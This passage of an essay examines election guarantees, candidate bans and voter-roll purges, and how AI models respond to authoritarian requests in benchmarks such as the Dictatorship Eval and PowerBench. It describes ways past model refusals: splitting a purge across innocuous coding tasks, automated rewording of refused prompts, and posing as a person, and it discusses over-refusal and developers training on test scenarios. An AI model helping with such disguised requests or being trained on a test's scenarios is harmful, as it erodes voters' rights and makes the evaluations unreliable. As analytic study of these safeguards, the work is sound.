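The Inter-American Court ruled that an administrative official could not impose such a restriction and ordered Venezuela to annul both bans. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal declared the judgment unenforceable, and the country left the Convention in 2013. The Inter-American Court applied the rule again in 2020, in the case of Gustavo Petro, who became Colombia's president in 2022. Colombia's inspector general had removed him as mayor of Bogotá and barred him from office for fifteen years.

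This rule would be easy for a model to apply, because a decision normally names the body that made it. But the rule offers no protection if the government controls the criminal courts. It also leaves little room for specialised electoral courts, such as the Brazilian one that barred Jair Bolsonaro in 2023, before his criminal conviction. The European Court of Human Rights has no equivalent rule and gives states more freedom to decide who may bar a candidate.

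### Four disputed exclusions

Four recent cases differ in who made the decision and what the candidate could do about it.

| Candidate | Allegation | Who decided | Appeal | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu, Romania | Breaking electoral rules before the annulled 2024 vote | Central Electoral Bureau, by 10 votes to 4 | Constitutional Court | The court upheld his exclusion in March 2025, and he missed the repeat election that May |
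| Marine Le Pen, France | Embezzling European Parliament funds | Paris criminal court | Court of appeal, then the Court of Cassation on points of law | The appeal court upheld her conviction in July 2026 but shortened the ban; a final ruling should come before the April 2027 election |
| Ekrem İmamoğlu, Turkey | Offering inducements for votes at a party congress, among other cases | Criminal court | Higher courts | The court sentenced him and imposed a new political ban in November 2026 |
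| María Corina Machado, Venezuela | Irregular asset declarations and support for US sanctions | Comptroller general | Supreme Tribunal | The tribunal upheld a 15-year ban in January 2024, and she missed that year's presidential election |

Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024 with 23% of the vote, after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok and for which he declared no spending. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days before the runoff, after the government declassified intelligence reports describing coordinated accounts and undeclared payments. When he registered for the repeat election, the electoral bureau reasoned that he could not meet the conditions for standing because he had already broken the rules that protect a fair vote.

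Defenders of the decision believe a candidate who gained from a hidden campaign should not get a second chance to benefit from it. Critics reply that officials removed the favourite without a conviction, relying partly on claims from the intelligence services. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. In September 2025, four months after the repeat election, prosecutors sent Georgescu for trial over an alleged plot against the constitutional order.

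The bureau had a serious reason to act, but its decision would fail the *López Mendoza* test, though that test does not bind Romania. An AI asked to draft the decision could have pointed out that there was no conviction and asked which legal provision let the bureau exclude someone on this ground. An outright refusal would have been harder to justify, since Romanian law made the bureau responsible for checking candidacies and the Constitutional Court responsible for reviewing the bureau's decisions.

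**Le Pen** had much fuller access to the courts. In March 2025 a Paris court convicted the far-right leader of embezzlement and barred her from office for five years, with immediate effect. L'Orient Today's *Court opens door to possible Le Pen presidential run, with ankle tag* (2026) reports that her allies accused the judges of influencing democratic competition, while her opponents argued that politicians must obey the same laws as everyone else. On the day of the verdict, the head of the Paris appeal court expressed concern about personal attacks on the three judges (Cour d'appel de Paris, *Jugement du tribunal judiciaire de Paris du 31 mars 2025*, 2025).

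The Star's *French Court set to rule on Le Pen's embezzlement appeal* (2026) reports that Marine Le Pen's lawyers told the appeal court she had never intended to commit an offence. The court convicted her again. LCP's *Marine Le Pen condamnée par la justice, mais éligible* reports that the court found the European Parliament had paid 2.8 million euros to assistants who really worked for her party, but ruled out personal enrichment.

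The appeal court reduced Le Pen's ban to 45 months and suspended 30 of them. She had already served the other 15. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Le Pen says she'll run for French presidency next year* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that this time had repaired the harm to public integrity. The judges also described the freedom to stand as "an essential condition for the democratic expression of universal suffrage". Under their reasoning, universal suffrage gives candidates some protection, but a judge weighs it against the offence. It would not give an AI grounds to refuse every request to exclude someone.

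Le Pen's appeal to the Court of Cassation suspends her prison sentence. 24matins' *Le Pen face à une échéance judiciaire clé avant la présidentielle* (2026) explains that the court will decide on 16 December whether to send constitutional questions in the case to the Conseil constitutionnel, which would have three months to answer. The Court of Cassation has said it could rule by early April, according to LCP's *Pourvoi de Marine Le Pen*. The first round of the presidential election is on 18 April.

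Even her present status is in dispute. *Présidentielle 2027* (Barbarit, 2026) reports that Didier Guérin, a retired senior judge of the Court of Cassation, maintains that she is ineligible until that court rules, and that her lawyers have complained about him to the judiciary's supervisory council. An AI that told an election official she was clearly eligible or clearly ineligible would be hiding a disagreement that only the courts can settle.

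İmamoğlu is the mayor of Istanbul and one of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's strongest rivals. On 18 November 2026 a court sentenced him to two years and one month in prison and banned him from politics. Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress* reports that prosecutors accused him and others of offering inducements for votes to make Özgür Özel leader of the Republican People's Party, then the main opposition party. The defendants denied it. Eight others received the same sentence, and the court acquitted the mayor of İzmir.

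İmamoğlu can appeal, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Ekrem Imamoglu?* (2026), but he has been in pretrial detention since March 2025 and is a defendant in a corruption trial with about 400 others. In 2022, a court banned him from politics for insulting election officials. Turkey's constitution requires presidents to have completed higher education, and Istanbul University annulled his degree the day before the police detained him. His office has released a copy of the 1995 degree, according to Euronews' *Turkish court blocks jailed Istanbul mayor from 2028 presidential race* (2026).

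The government says that the courts are independent and that mayors are not above the law, while İmamoğlu's supporters point to the number of cases and their timing. Hürriyet Daily News reports that earlier in 2026 the court in the congress case also reinstated Özel's predecessor as party leader, and that Özel left to found a new party with 90 members of parliament. Each case can look like ordinary law enforcement, with a named offence, a criminal court and a right of appeal, but together they have left a leading presidential candidate in jail and the main opposition party split. Erdoğan was himself mayor of Istanbul in 1998 when a court convicted him for reciting a poem, and the conviction kept him out of the 2002 election.

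The *López Mendoza* test would not catch this pattern, because criminal courts imposed the bans. A model that handled only the congress case might also miss it, unless it searched for İmamoğlu's name and considered the results.

**Machado** is the easiest of the four to judge. Venezuela's comptroller announced her 15-year ban in June 2023, when she was the favourite in the opposition's presidential primary. She won the primary in October with more than 90% of the vote. The government accused her of leaving items out of her asset declarations and of supporting foreign sanctions that harmed the country. Her supporters replied that no criminal court had convicted her and that she never had a real chance to defend herself.

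The same office had barred López in the same way, and the Inter-American Court had already ruled against that ban. Venezuela's government no longer recognised the court, but Article 42 of its own constitution allows political rights to be suspended only by a final court judgment. The Supreme Tribunal had ruled in 2008 that the comptroller's bans were lawful, so an official could have cited a domestic precedent. An AI asked to draft the ban could still have refused under Article 42, because the comptroller was imposing it rather than a court. That article is more useful here than any promise of periodic elections because it specifies who may take away the right to stand.

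### A request for a legal file on a candidate

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI to compile a legal file on an opposition mayor who may run for president. The lawyer uploads a court judgment, some asset declarations and a copy of the electoral law, and wants a memo on whether the mayor is eligible.

If the lawyer works for the electoral commission and is checking every candidate, this is ordinary legal work. The commission has to decide who is eligible, and it will decide less well without good legal advice. A lawyer for a rival party may also have a legitimate reason to ask. In Senegal, another opposition candidate, Thierno Alassane Sall, brought the challenge to Karim Wade's nationality. A model that refused such requests because they might remove a rival from the ballot would fail to help enforce rules that every candidate has to meet.

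Several facts would make the AI more confident that it should help:

- the rule existed before the mayor became a serious candidate
- the judgment is final, or the memo clearly states that it isn't
- the body that will decide has the legal power to do so
- the mayor will see the file and can appeal before officials print the ballots.

The AI can check published law for the date of the rule and the powers of the deciding body. It can usually tell from the judgment whether an appeal is still possible, and it can include the mayor's best arguments in the memo without anyone's permission. If the lawyer accepts a memo that includes them, the request looks more like a real attempt to answer the question.

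Now suppose the lawyer works for the sitting president. The lawyer uploads ten years of the mayor's tax, university and phone records and asks the AI to find any offence that carries a political ban, then rank the offences by how quickly a court could convict. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned prosecutors against choosing a person first and then looking for an offence. Asking for a ranking by speed makes the purpose even clearer, because the seriousness of an offence does not depend on how soon the election is.

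The AI should refuse to do that search. It should also refuse to leave out a letter that confirms the mayor's degree, to backdate a complaint, or to time the filing so that an appeal cannot finish before the vote. It could still explain which offences lead to disqualification, since the law is published and candidates need to know it too. An entrenched guarantee of elections would add little to the case for refusing. The stronger grounds are the rules on fair trials, the limits on the president's power over prosecutions, and any article like Venezuela's that reserves disqualification for the courts.

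Many requests would fall between these two. A prosecutor investigating missing public money might ask a model to organise thousands of invoices as evidence against a suspect who leads the polls. The files against Le Pen and İmamoğlu could both have looked like this to the model. Both politicians denied the charges, and supporters of each called the prosecution political. The facts that distinguish the cases are mostly outside the file, such as how independent the judges are, whether other opposition figures face similar charges, and whether the suspect has been able to campaign in the meantime.

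A model can look for reports on these things, but it would judge a whole country's courts poorly. If it refused to help prosecutors wherever the courts were weak, it would also protect corrupt politicians in those countries, including members of the governing party. It could instead organise the evidence, mark what supports the defence and decline to write conclusions that the documents don't support. That would make a dishonest case somewhat harder to build, though a prosecutor with a cooperative judge might not need a strong case. The mayor's lawyer might also upload the same invoices and ask for nearly the same memo, to see what the prosecutor could use.

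## Do the guarantees forbid manipulating voter rolls?

Disqualified candidates usually find out at once and can go to court, but voters removed from the roll may find out only at the polling station, when it is too late to appeal. Removing voters from the roll is therefore a less noticeable way to win an election than excluding a rival, though officials also have to remove names for good reasons.

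List maintenance is the routine work of keeping a voter roll accurate. Officials add people who reach voting age, correct addresses, and remove people who have died, moved away, registered twice or lost the right to vote. The law usually requires this, because a neglected roll gets less accurate every year. In *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India*, India's chief justice, Kant (2026), wrote that the roll "is not a static document" and that wrongful inclusions affect the equality of votes just as wrongful exclusions do. An outdated roll also makes turnout look lower than it was, leads officials to print too many ballots, and might let someone vote in a dead neighbour's name.

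A guarantee of universal suffrage clearly forbids officials from deleting people they know are eligible. It is much less clear about mistakes, some of which are unavoidable on a list of millions. South Africa's constitution requires a common voters roll, but it doesn't specify what evidence officials need to remove a name, how much notice they must give, or how many errors are too many. Brazil's guarantee likewise didn't settle whether officials could cancel the registrations of voters who missed biometric appointments.

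### How an accurate program can make mostly wrong matches

Suppose a roll has 10 million names, and 50,000 of them belong to people who are no longer eligible. A registrar runs a program that compares the roll with other government records. The program finds 90% of the ineligible names and wrongly flags 1% of the eligible ones.

| | On the roll | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 |
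| Eligible | 9,950,000 | 99,500 | 9,850,500 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 144,500 | 9,855,500 |

About 69% of the flagged names belong to eligible voters. The program wrongly flags only a small share of eligible voters, but they outnumber ineligible ones 199 to 1, so it still produces more wrong matches than right ones. To get the eligible share below half, the program would have to flag fewer than about 0.45% of eligible voters. If checking another identifier, such as a national ID number, cut the error rate to 0.01% and the program still found the same 45,000 ineligible names, it would wrongly flag only 995 people, or about 2% of all flagged names.

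Sending letters to everyone on the list helps only partly. If half of the eligible voters reply and the registrar deletes everyone who doesn't, 49,750 eligible people still lose their registrations, which is more than the number of ineligible names the program found.

The errors may also affect some voters more than others. Name-matching programs make more mistakes in communities where many people share a few surnames, or where clerks have spelled the same name in several ways. Renters tend to move more often than homeowners, so their records are more likely to conflict.

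Suppose 80% of the eligible voters belong to a majority group that favours the government by 55% to 45%, and 20% belong to a minority that favours the opposition by 70% to 30%. If everyone votes, the election is a tie, with 4,975,000 votes each. Now suppose the program wrongly flags 0.5% of the majority and 3% of the minority. The overall error rate is still 1%, and the program still flags 99,500 eligible voters, but 59,700 of them come from the minority. If the registrar deletes them all, the government loses 39,800 votes and the opposition loses 59,700, so the government wins by 19,900. With a 1% error rate in both groups, the election would still be a tie.

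This can happen even if nothing in the program refers to a party or a group. An honest registrar might never notice, but a dishonest one could try several reasonable matching rules on an old copy of the roll and ask for only the one that removed the most opposition voters.

### Crosscheck and the cost of a simple rule

In the United States each state keeps its own voter roll, so a person can be on two rolls. The Interstate Crosscheck Program, run by Kansas, collected the rolls of participating states and looked for registrations with the same first name, last name and date of birth.

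Different people share a name and date of birth more often than one might expect. Imagine 1,000 men with the same first and last name whose dates of birth are spread evenly over 50 years. They form 499,500 pairs, and there are about 18,262 possible dates, so about 27 pairs will share one by chance. A match may also be a single person who moved and registered in the new state without cancelling the old registration, and who does nothing wrong by voting once.

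Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, estimated that about one voter in 4,000 voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. The true rate may be lower, because election workers sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. Such mistakes in 1.3% of records would explain all of the apparent double votes.

Goel and colleagues then studied a group of states that had shared social security numbers, which made it easier to tell whether two matching registrations belonged to one person. They tested a plausible strategy for preventing double voting, which is to delete the older of two registrations that share a name and a date of birth. They found that it could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. This estimate assumes that states apply the rule without further checks, and is not a count of people who lost their vote. But the rule takes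 only a few lines of code, and an official could sincerely ask for it to prevent fraud.

A model could help more by mentioning this result than by refusing. The registrar has a legal duty to deal with duplicates, and a script that also compares social security numbers would make far fewer mistakes.

### US limits on removals near an election

The US Constitution bars states from denying the vote on grounds such as race and sex, but the detailed rules on removing voters from the rolls come from an ordinary statute, the National Voter Registration Act of 1993. It requires most states to make a reasonable effort to remove voters who have died or moved. Before removing someone for moving away, a state generally needs the voter's written confirmation. Otherwise it must send a notice and wait until two federal general elections have passed without a reply or a vote.

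States must also finish any program of systematic removals at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. Individual removals can continue after that, for example when a voter dies or asks to be removed. The deadline gives voters time to find and correct mistakes. A model can also check this date, much as it can check the end of a president's term. If an analyst in a US registrar's office asks in mid-October of an election year for a script that deletes everyone on a list of people who have moved, the model can determine that the deadline has passed.

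Courts have disagreed about removals of suspected non-citizens. In 2012 Florida compared its roll with federal immigration records during the 90 days before the election, and a federal appeals court later held that this broke the 90-day rule. In August 2024 Virginia's governor ordered daily removals of people whose motor vehicle records suggested they were not citizens. The state's lawyers argued that the rule did not protect people who had never been eligible, and that officials handled each case individually. A federal judge ordered Virginia to restore about 1,600 registrations, but the Supreme Court suspended most of that order shortly before election day without giving reasons. Some of the people removed were citizens.

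More recently, the Justice Department sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., for their unredacted voter rolls, which include driver's licence numbers and partial social security numbers. It argued that it needed them to check whether states were maintaining their lists as the law requires. State officials replied that the law did not entitle the department to so much private data, and critics feared that faulty matching on a national scale would lead to voters being wrongly removed.

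The Sixth Circuit was the first appeals court to rule on these demands (CBS News, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information*, 2026). The case could reach the Supreme Court (Harding, *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls*, 2026). By October, judges had thrown out the vast majority of the lawsuits (ProPublica, *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits*, 2026).

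These rulings are about access to data, so they don't establish whether any state's roll is accurate. They also show how the work can be divided among one government that collects the lists, another agency that matches them, and a county clerk who deletes the names.

### India's Special Intensive Revision

India's Election Commission, an independent constitutional body, has removed names on a much larger scale. In June 2025 it ordered a Special Intensive Revision, or SIR, of the roll in the state of Bihar, which was due to vote that November. The Commission had last checked Bihar's roll this thoroughly in 2003.

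All 78.9 million people on the roll had to return a form within about a month, or the Commission would leave them off the new draft roll. The Commission accepted an entry on the 2003 roll as evidence of eligibility unless something contradicted it. Everyone else also had to provide at least one document from a suggested list of eleven, such as a passport or birth certificate. The list omitted the Aadhaar identity card, the ration card and the Commission's own voter card, all of which are very common.

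The draft roll left out about 6.5 million people. The Commission recorded 2.2 million of them as dead, 3.6 million as permanently moved or not found, and 700,000 as registered in more than one place. After a period for claims and objections, it removed another 366,000 names and added 2.15 million. The final roll had 74.2 million names, 4.7 million fewer than before the revision.

The Association for Democratic Reforms and other petitioners asked the Supreme Court to stop the revision. They argued that people already on the roll should not have to prove their eligibility again, and that officials could not delete them just for failing to return a form. They relied partly on a 1995 judgment, which held that officials who doubt a listed voter's citizenship must tell the voter why and allow a response. They also proposed checking only the areas with known problems.

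The Commission replied that two decades of migration, unreported deaths and duplicate entries had made the roll unreliable, and that parties of all kinds had complained about it. It also cited illegal immigration. It pointed out that its list of documents was longer than the one used in 2003, that it had sent officials to every household, and that nobody had appealed against the last 366,000 deletions. The lack of appeals is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who don't know they have lost their registration, or can't get help with the paperwork, don't appeal either.

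While the case was pending, the court ordered the Commission to publish the names of the missing 6.5 million people and the reasons for their omission, and to accept Aadhaar cards as proof of identity. It also told political parties and legal volunteers to help people file claims. In May 2026, six months after Bihar voted, the court unanimously upheld the revision.

Kant wrote that an entry on the roll creates a presumption that the voter is eligible, but that the Commission may test that presumption. The court limited the 1995 judgment to disputes about particular voters and held that a check of the whole roll could follow a different procedure. By contrast, US federal law restricts systematic removals more than individual ones near an election.

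The court also held that proportionality "does not demand perfection", and that the data did not show disenfranchisement widespread enough to make the design unconstitutional. It did not say what number would have been enough. It accepted that the original plan had raised legitimate concerns about documents, transparency and access, and relied on the safeguards it had added. An official who cites the judgment to support a similar revision would therefore need to include those safeguards.

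### Software flags and later phases

The Commission extended the revision to nine more states and three territories in October 2025, and to another 16 states and three territories in May 2026. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI’s Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls* reports that the revision had deleted more than 130 million names by October 2026. The effect varied widely by state.

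| State | Fall in the number of voters | Share of the previous roll |
|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 20.5 million | 13.3% |
| Chhattisgarh | 2.5 million | 11.8% |
| West Bengal | 8.4 million | 10.9% |
| Bihar | 4.7 million | 6% |
| Kerala | 0.9 million | 3.2% |

In these later phases, officials tried to link each voter to a record from the previous intensive revision. If they couldn't find a link, or if the Commission's software flagged a "logical discrepancy", the voter received a notice and had to prove their eligibility with documents. A discrepancy might be a parent's name that differed between two records, or an age gap between parent and child that seemed too small. A discrepancy can indicate a false entry, but it can also result from a spelling mistake that a clerk made twenty years ago.

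Scroll's *Muslims accounted for 70% of 27 lakh voters under adjudication* (2026) reported a Sabar Institute analysis of 2.7 million voters in West Bengal whose cases went to adjudication. Muslims made up 70% of them, compared with about 27% of the state's population in the 2011 census. Any errors in this process would therefore have fallen mainly on Muslims. The analysis does not show how many of these people were eligible, so it does not give the error rate for Muslims or for other voters.

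The Supreme Court had the Commission set up tribunals for people who lost their registrations. According to Supreme Court Observer, 19 tribunals had decided about 100,000 appeals as of September and had more than 3.7 million left. Sibal (2026) states in *The missing votes and the politics of electoral deletion* that the tribunals restored the overwhelming majority of the names whose removal people had challenged. But Sibal represents the petitioners, and the tribunals had decided less than 3% of the appeals, possibly including the easiest ones. Still, if most of the remaining appeals are also valid, millions of eligible people lost their vote, and a ruling after the election cannot give it back.

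Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026) calls the removals arbitrary and deeply flawed. Gupta (2026), in *India’s SIR Voter Purge Shows Digital Authoritarianism in Action*, argues that people abroad trust India's elections because they assume the roll is honest, and that the revision undermines this assumption. Singh (2026), in *The Law Is on ECI’s Side*, replies that correcting the voter list is lawful.

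Defenders also cite the election results. Hindustan Times' *Amid 'vote chori' row, poll body's Bengal data points to seats* (2026) reports that the Trinamool Congress, whose leader had challenged the revision in court, won all five West Bengal seats with the most deletions. This is some evidence against the claim that the deletions decided those seats, but a party can win a safe seat despite losing many eligible supporters. A more useful test would compare the winning margin in each close seat with the number of eligible people removed there.

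Delhi's draft roll left out 4,756,722 people, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to hear plea on October 28 against ECI move* (2026). That was about a third of the city's voters. Officials told those who objected to apply as new voters. At a hearing on 28 October, the judges asked why. Jain's *Delhi SIR : Why Deleted Voters Asked To File Form 6* (2026) reports that the Commission agreed to consider other forms for people who had moved. According to The Hitavada's *SC asks EC to address concerns over Delhi SIR* (2026), the court also told the Commission to find a way to contact the missing voters. The judges observed that a voter's absence did not forfeit the right to vote.

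At the same hearing, the judges clarified that they had never ruled on whether the "logical discrepancy" category was lawful. They had not considered it in the Bihar judgment and had allowed it in West Bengal only as an interim measure. Earlier that month, Benwal (2026), in *Supreme Court Must Revisit Verdict Upholding SIR*, reported that Justice Abhay Oka, a retired member of the court, wanted it to reconsider the Bihar judgment. A model that told an Indian official the Supreme Court had approved the software flags would be wrong, even though the court has upheld the revision in Bihar.

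### Deletion as data work

Both sides of the dispute over India's voter roll revision can appeal to universal suffrage. The petitioners argue that the revision excludes eligible citizens, while the Commission argues that only eligible citizens should choose the government. The guarantee supports both including eligible citizens and keeping ineligible people off the rolls, but it does not specify how many eligible voters officials may risk excluding to find one ineligible voter.

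The wording of a request seldom helps a model decide either. A bill that postpones an election contains a date and a decision that bars a candidate contains a name, but a request for work on a voter roll may contain neither. The analyst who wants to delete everyone on a list of people who have moved could divide the job over a week, asking on Monday for code that standardises the spelling of names and on Tuesday for a function that scores how similar two records are. On Wednesday, the analyst asks the model to lower the score needed for a match from 0.95 to 0.85 because the program is missing too many people. A colleague asks for a template for the notices, and someone in another office asks for a query that cancels the registration of anyone who hasn't replied within ten days.

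Hospitals and banks use nearly the same code to clean up their records. The change from 0.95 to 0.85 could remove thousands of eligible voters, but the function alone doesn't show how many, or which party they support. If each request arrives in a separate conversation, no conversation contains the whole plan. Even the person who asks for the code may not know what others will do with it.

Some requests do reveal a violation. If the analyst asks to use the lower score only in opposition districts, or to delete people with Muslim surnames, universal suffrage and equality rules plainly forbid it. Article 325 of India's constitution, for example, bars officials from excluding anyone from the roll only because of religion, race, caste or sex. But a careful official would not need to mention party or religion in the request, because a rule that looks neutral can have much the same effect.

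A model can still make an honest mistake less likely. It can write the script to mark records for review instead of deleting them, require another identifier, and keep a copy of every entry it changes. It can also have the script count the flagged names by district. In the hypothetical election, this might have revealed that the program was flagging minority voters six times as often as others. That would not prove bias, since people in a university town move more often, but the registrar would know where to check before sending any notices. But a registrar who wanted the bias could remove the review step with one line of code.

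## What do AI developers' rules say about elections, and what do models do when asked?

An official who wants help with a biased purge of voter rolls or a bill that delays an election may well turn to a commercial AI model, whose developer has usually published rules on how people may use it. OpenAI's rules mention elections and civic participation only in broad terms. Anthropic's rules are more detailed, but they mostly concern campaigners, fraudsters and propagandists, not the officials who run elections.

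### Rules for governments and rules for users

OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* comes closest to a rule for officials. In it, OpenAI promises not to support using AI to break the laws that govern public authority, or to "circumvent the elections", audits and approvals that keep that authority accountable. The principles bind OpenAI when it decides which national security and law enforcement work to accept, and they apply to its government partners through contracts and restrictions on use. They may not cover an electoral commission that cleans a voter roll, since it is usually neither a security service nor a police force, or a parliamentary aide with an ordinary ChatGPT account.

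OpenAI does not define "circumvent". A president who cancels an election has clearly circumvented it. But the word may not cover a parliament that moves an election by ten months through a valid statute, since on a literal reading this changes the election rather than avoiding it. It also may not cover a commission that bars the leading candidate but still holds the vote on time. The promise about the laws that govern public authority helps more in a case like Senegal's, where the delay violated the constitution. It is less clear what OpenAI would do while a country's courts were still deciding. The company expects its decisions on particular projects to clarify the principles over time, much like case law, but it promises only to share those decisions internally.

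Two narrower limits in the same document might matter more in practice. OpenAI will not support systems that decide, without proper human judgment, matters that directly affect a particular person's rights. This would cover a program that removes voters from the rolls without human review, if a security or law enforcement agency ran it. OpenAI also rules out domestic uses that fabricate or manipulate evidence, which would include backdating a complaint against an opposition mayor.

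OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI commits to not letting anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or for "eroding participation in civic processes". This covers every deployment, including software that a ministry builds on OpenAI's models. Martorell and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI document for a similar commitment on civic participation, so the company seems to have retained it.

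The commitment appears in the document's overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers. The instructions to the model come afterwards, and each has a level of authority. Developers and users cannot override the root-level rules, most of which prohibit actions such as breaking the law or contributing to catastrophic risks. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

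Deleting eligible people from the roll clearly erodes participation. A delayed election is a harder case because voters still take part eventually. The phrase could also cover too much. Voter ID laws, for example, may lower turnout, but legislators in many democracies propose them openly. A model that treated all such laws as an erosion of civic participation would refuse a lot of ordinary legislative work.

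Anthropic's Usage Policy bars customers from using its model Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, create fake content to influence political debate, commit voter fraud, interfere with voting systems or mislead people about how to vote, according to the company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for violations, and a threat intelligence team investigates organised abuse. The ban on interfering with voting systems could cover tampering with a voter roll. But nothing on the list obviously covers a bill that lengthens parliament's term or a decision that disqualifies a candidate, since an official can sign either one in public without deceiving anybody.

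### Direct requests and disguised ones

*The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, tested how models respond to authoritarian requests. In March 2026, Hall gave 138 scenarios to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Some involved governments, such as building a mass surveillance system, and others involved companies, such as hiding an AI model's safety problems from inspectors. AI judges scored each response out of 5, rotating so that no model graded itself. A score of at least 4 counted as resistance. This standard is looser than refusal, because a model could score 4 by resisting only the harmful parts of a request.

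Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini resisted most of them, Grok about half, and DeepSeek about a fifth. Models complied somewhat more often when Hall used milder wording. When he spread a request over several messages, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, while DeepSeek always complied.

Most of this resistance disappeared when Hall asked for routine changes to software that had an authoritarian purpose. All five models complied almost every time, although the surrounding code made the purpose fairly obvious. Claude sometimes added a warning and very occasionally refused. Hall concludes that the models could not evaluate the systems they were helping to build, even where their developers' published rules required them to.

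This result matters most for voter rolls, because requests to clean them often involve code. A model that checked the surrounding files more closely might detect that a registrar's program singles out opposition districts.

Hall tested the models without the extra instructions that companies often add to their products, so the results may not match what a user of a particular app would see. Hall had also not yet compared the judges' scores with human ratings, so the results give a rough picture of the models.

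Newer models have generally done better. Live in the Future's blog post *The Alignment Tax* lists the scores of 20 models, taken from the test's leaderboard on 20 July 2026. By then the test had nine difficulty levels and used 103 held-out scenarios, which were set aside so that developers could not train on them.

| Model | Developer | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91.3% |
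| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 75.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1% |

Claude Fable 5 also resisted in 22 of 24 scenarios where the harm built up over a series of coding tasks, while the Chinese model GLM 5.2 resisted in one of 21. Part of Claude's large apparent improvement since March probably comes from the new scenarios, because Claude Opus 4.6, which had complied with nearly all of the coding requests in March, resisted in 71% of these.

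The blog post gives Llama 4 Maverick a score of 0% overall but 100% on direct requests, which is possible only if the overall score excludes direct requests. The leaderboard measures only how models respond to authoritarian requests, so it can't support the post's argument that high-scoring models refuse harmless work, such as analysing voter data.

Developers may also train their models to do well on the test. When Claude Opus 4.8 came out, Hall's newsletter Free Systems reported that Anthropic was using the Dictatorship Eval to train and evaluate its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 describes one measure only as "inspired by" Hall's test. If Anthropic trained Claude on the published scenarios, a high score on them would be weaker evidence of how it handles new requests. Hall wants to keep future scenarios secret for this reason.

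### Political harm and power grabs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, adapted Hall's test into 96 short requests, twelve for each of eight categories: election manipulation, press censorship, military coups, surveillance, suppression of the opposition, personality cults, democratic erosion and ethnic persecution. They did not publish a separate refusal rate for the election requests, but they compared 58 of the political requests with 58 non-political requests of similar severity, such as hacking and harassment.

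| Model | Political requests refused | Non-political requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 96.6% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 84.2% |

All eight models refused the political requests less often than the requests involving other kinds of harm. This suggests that developers have done more to prevent those other harms, although the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched severity, and it is hard to say how much hacking is as bad as rigging an election.

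DeepSeek's result also differs greatly from the one in Hall's test, where a DeepSeek model complied with nearly 80% of direct requests. The two studies used different wording and scoring, and perhaps different versions of the model, so one score is a poor guide to how a model would respond to a particular official.

A refusal may not last if the user keeps trying. Liu and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 144 requests, using a program that could reword each refused request many times. In English, GPT-5.5 eventually complied with 64% of the requests it had first refused, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers call these results preliminary. Few officials would have such a program, but a determined official could do some of the rewording by hand.

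PowerBench, the test by Martorell and colleagues, uses requests that are less obviously harmful. In its 576 main requests, users ask for help gaining power, reducing someone else's power, or taking someone else's power for themselves (which the researchers call power grabbing). None of these requests involves illegal means. The researchers also wrote 192 control requests, such as requests for dark fiction, that do not shift power but that a cautious model might refuse for other reasons.

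The 24 models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of requests to reduce another party's power, and 23.6% of power grabs. They refused 20.3% of the control requests. Models refused 13.8% of power grabs when one person would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would. Average refusal rates for power-related requests ranged from 1% to 35% across models.

The 41.3% figure is probably the most relevant to a government that wants to avoid an election, because voters as a whole would lose power. Models gave significant help with more than half of these requests. That may not be a failure, since many of the requests might be legitimate. For example, an opposition party that wants help winning an election is also trying to take power from the people who hold it.

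Models refused requests about government more often than average, which could help in cases involving elections. But how powerful the user already was had little effect on refusals. There was no clear difference between newcomers and dominant users within any of the three types of request, although a modest one appeared when the types were combined. Election guarantees mainly restrain people who are already in power, so the user's position is important in judging these requests.

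The odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. A ministry that used an agent to request drafts might therefore get more refusals, unless the agent posed as a person. Many models also refused more often in some languages than in others, but which languages these were varied by model, so a test in English may be a poor guide to how a model would respond to an official in Dakar writing in French.

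PowerBench measures only a model's first answer, and the researchers switched off reasoning, the step-by-step work many models do before they answer. In an early check of eight models, switching reasoning on lowered the refusal rate. One AI judge graded all the responses, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of a sample of 60.

### Anthropic's election tests

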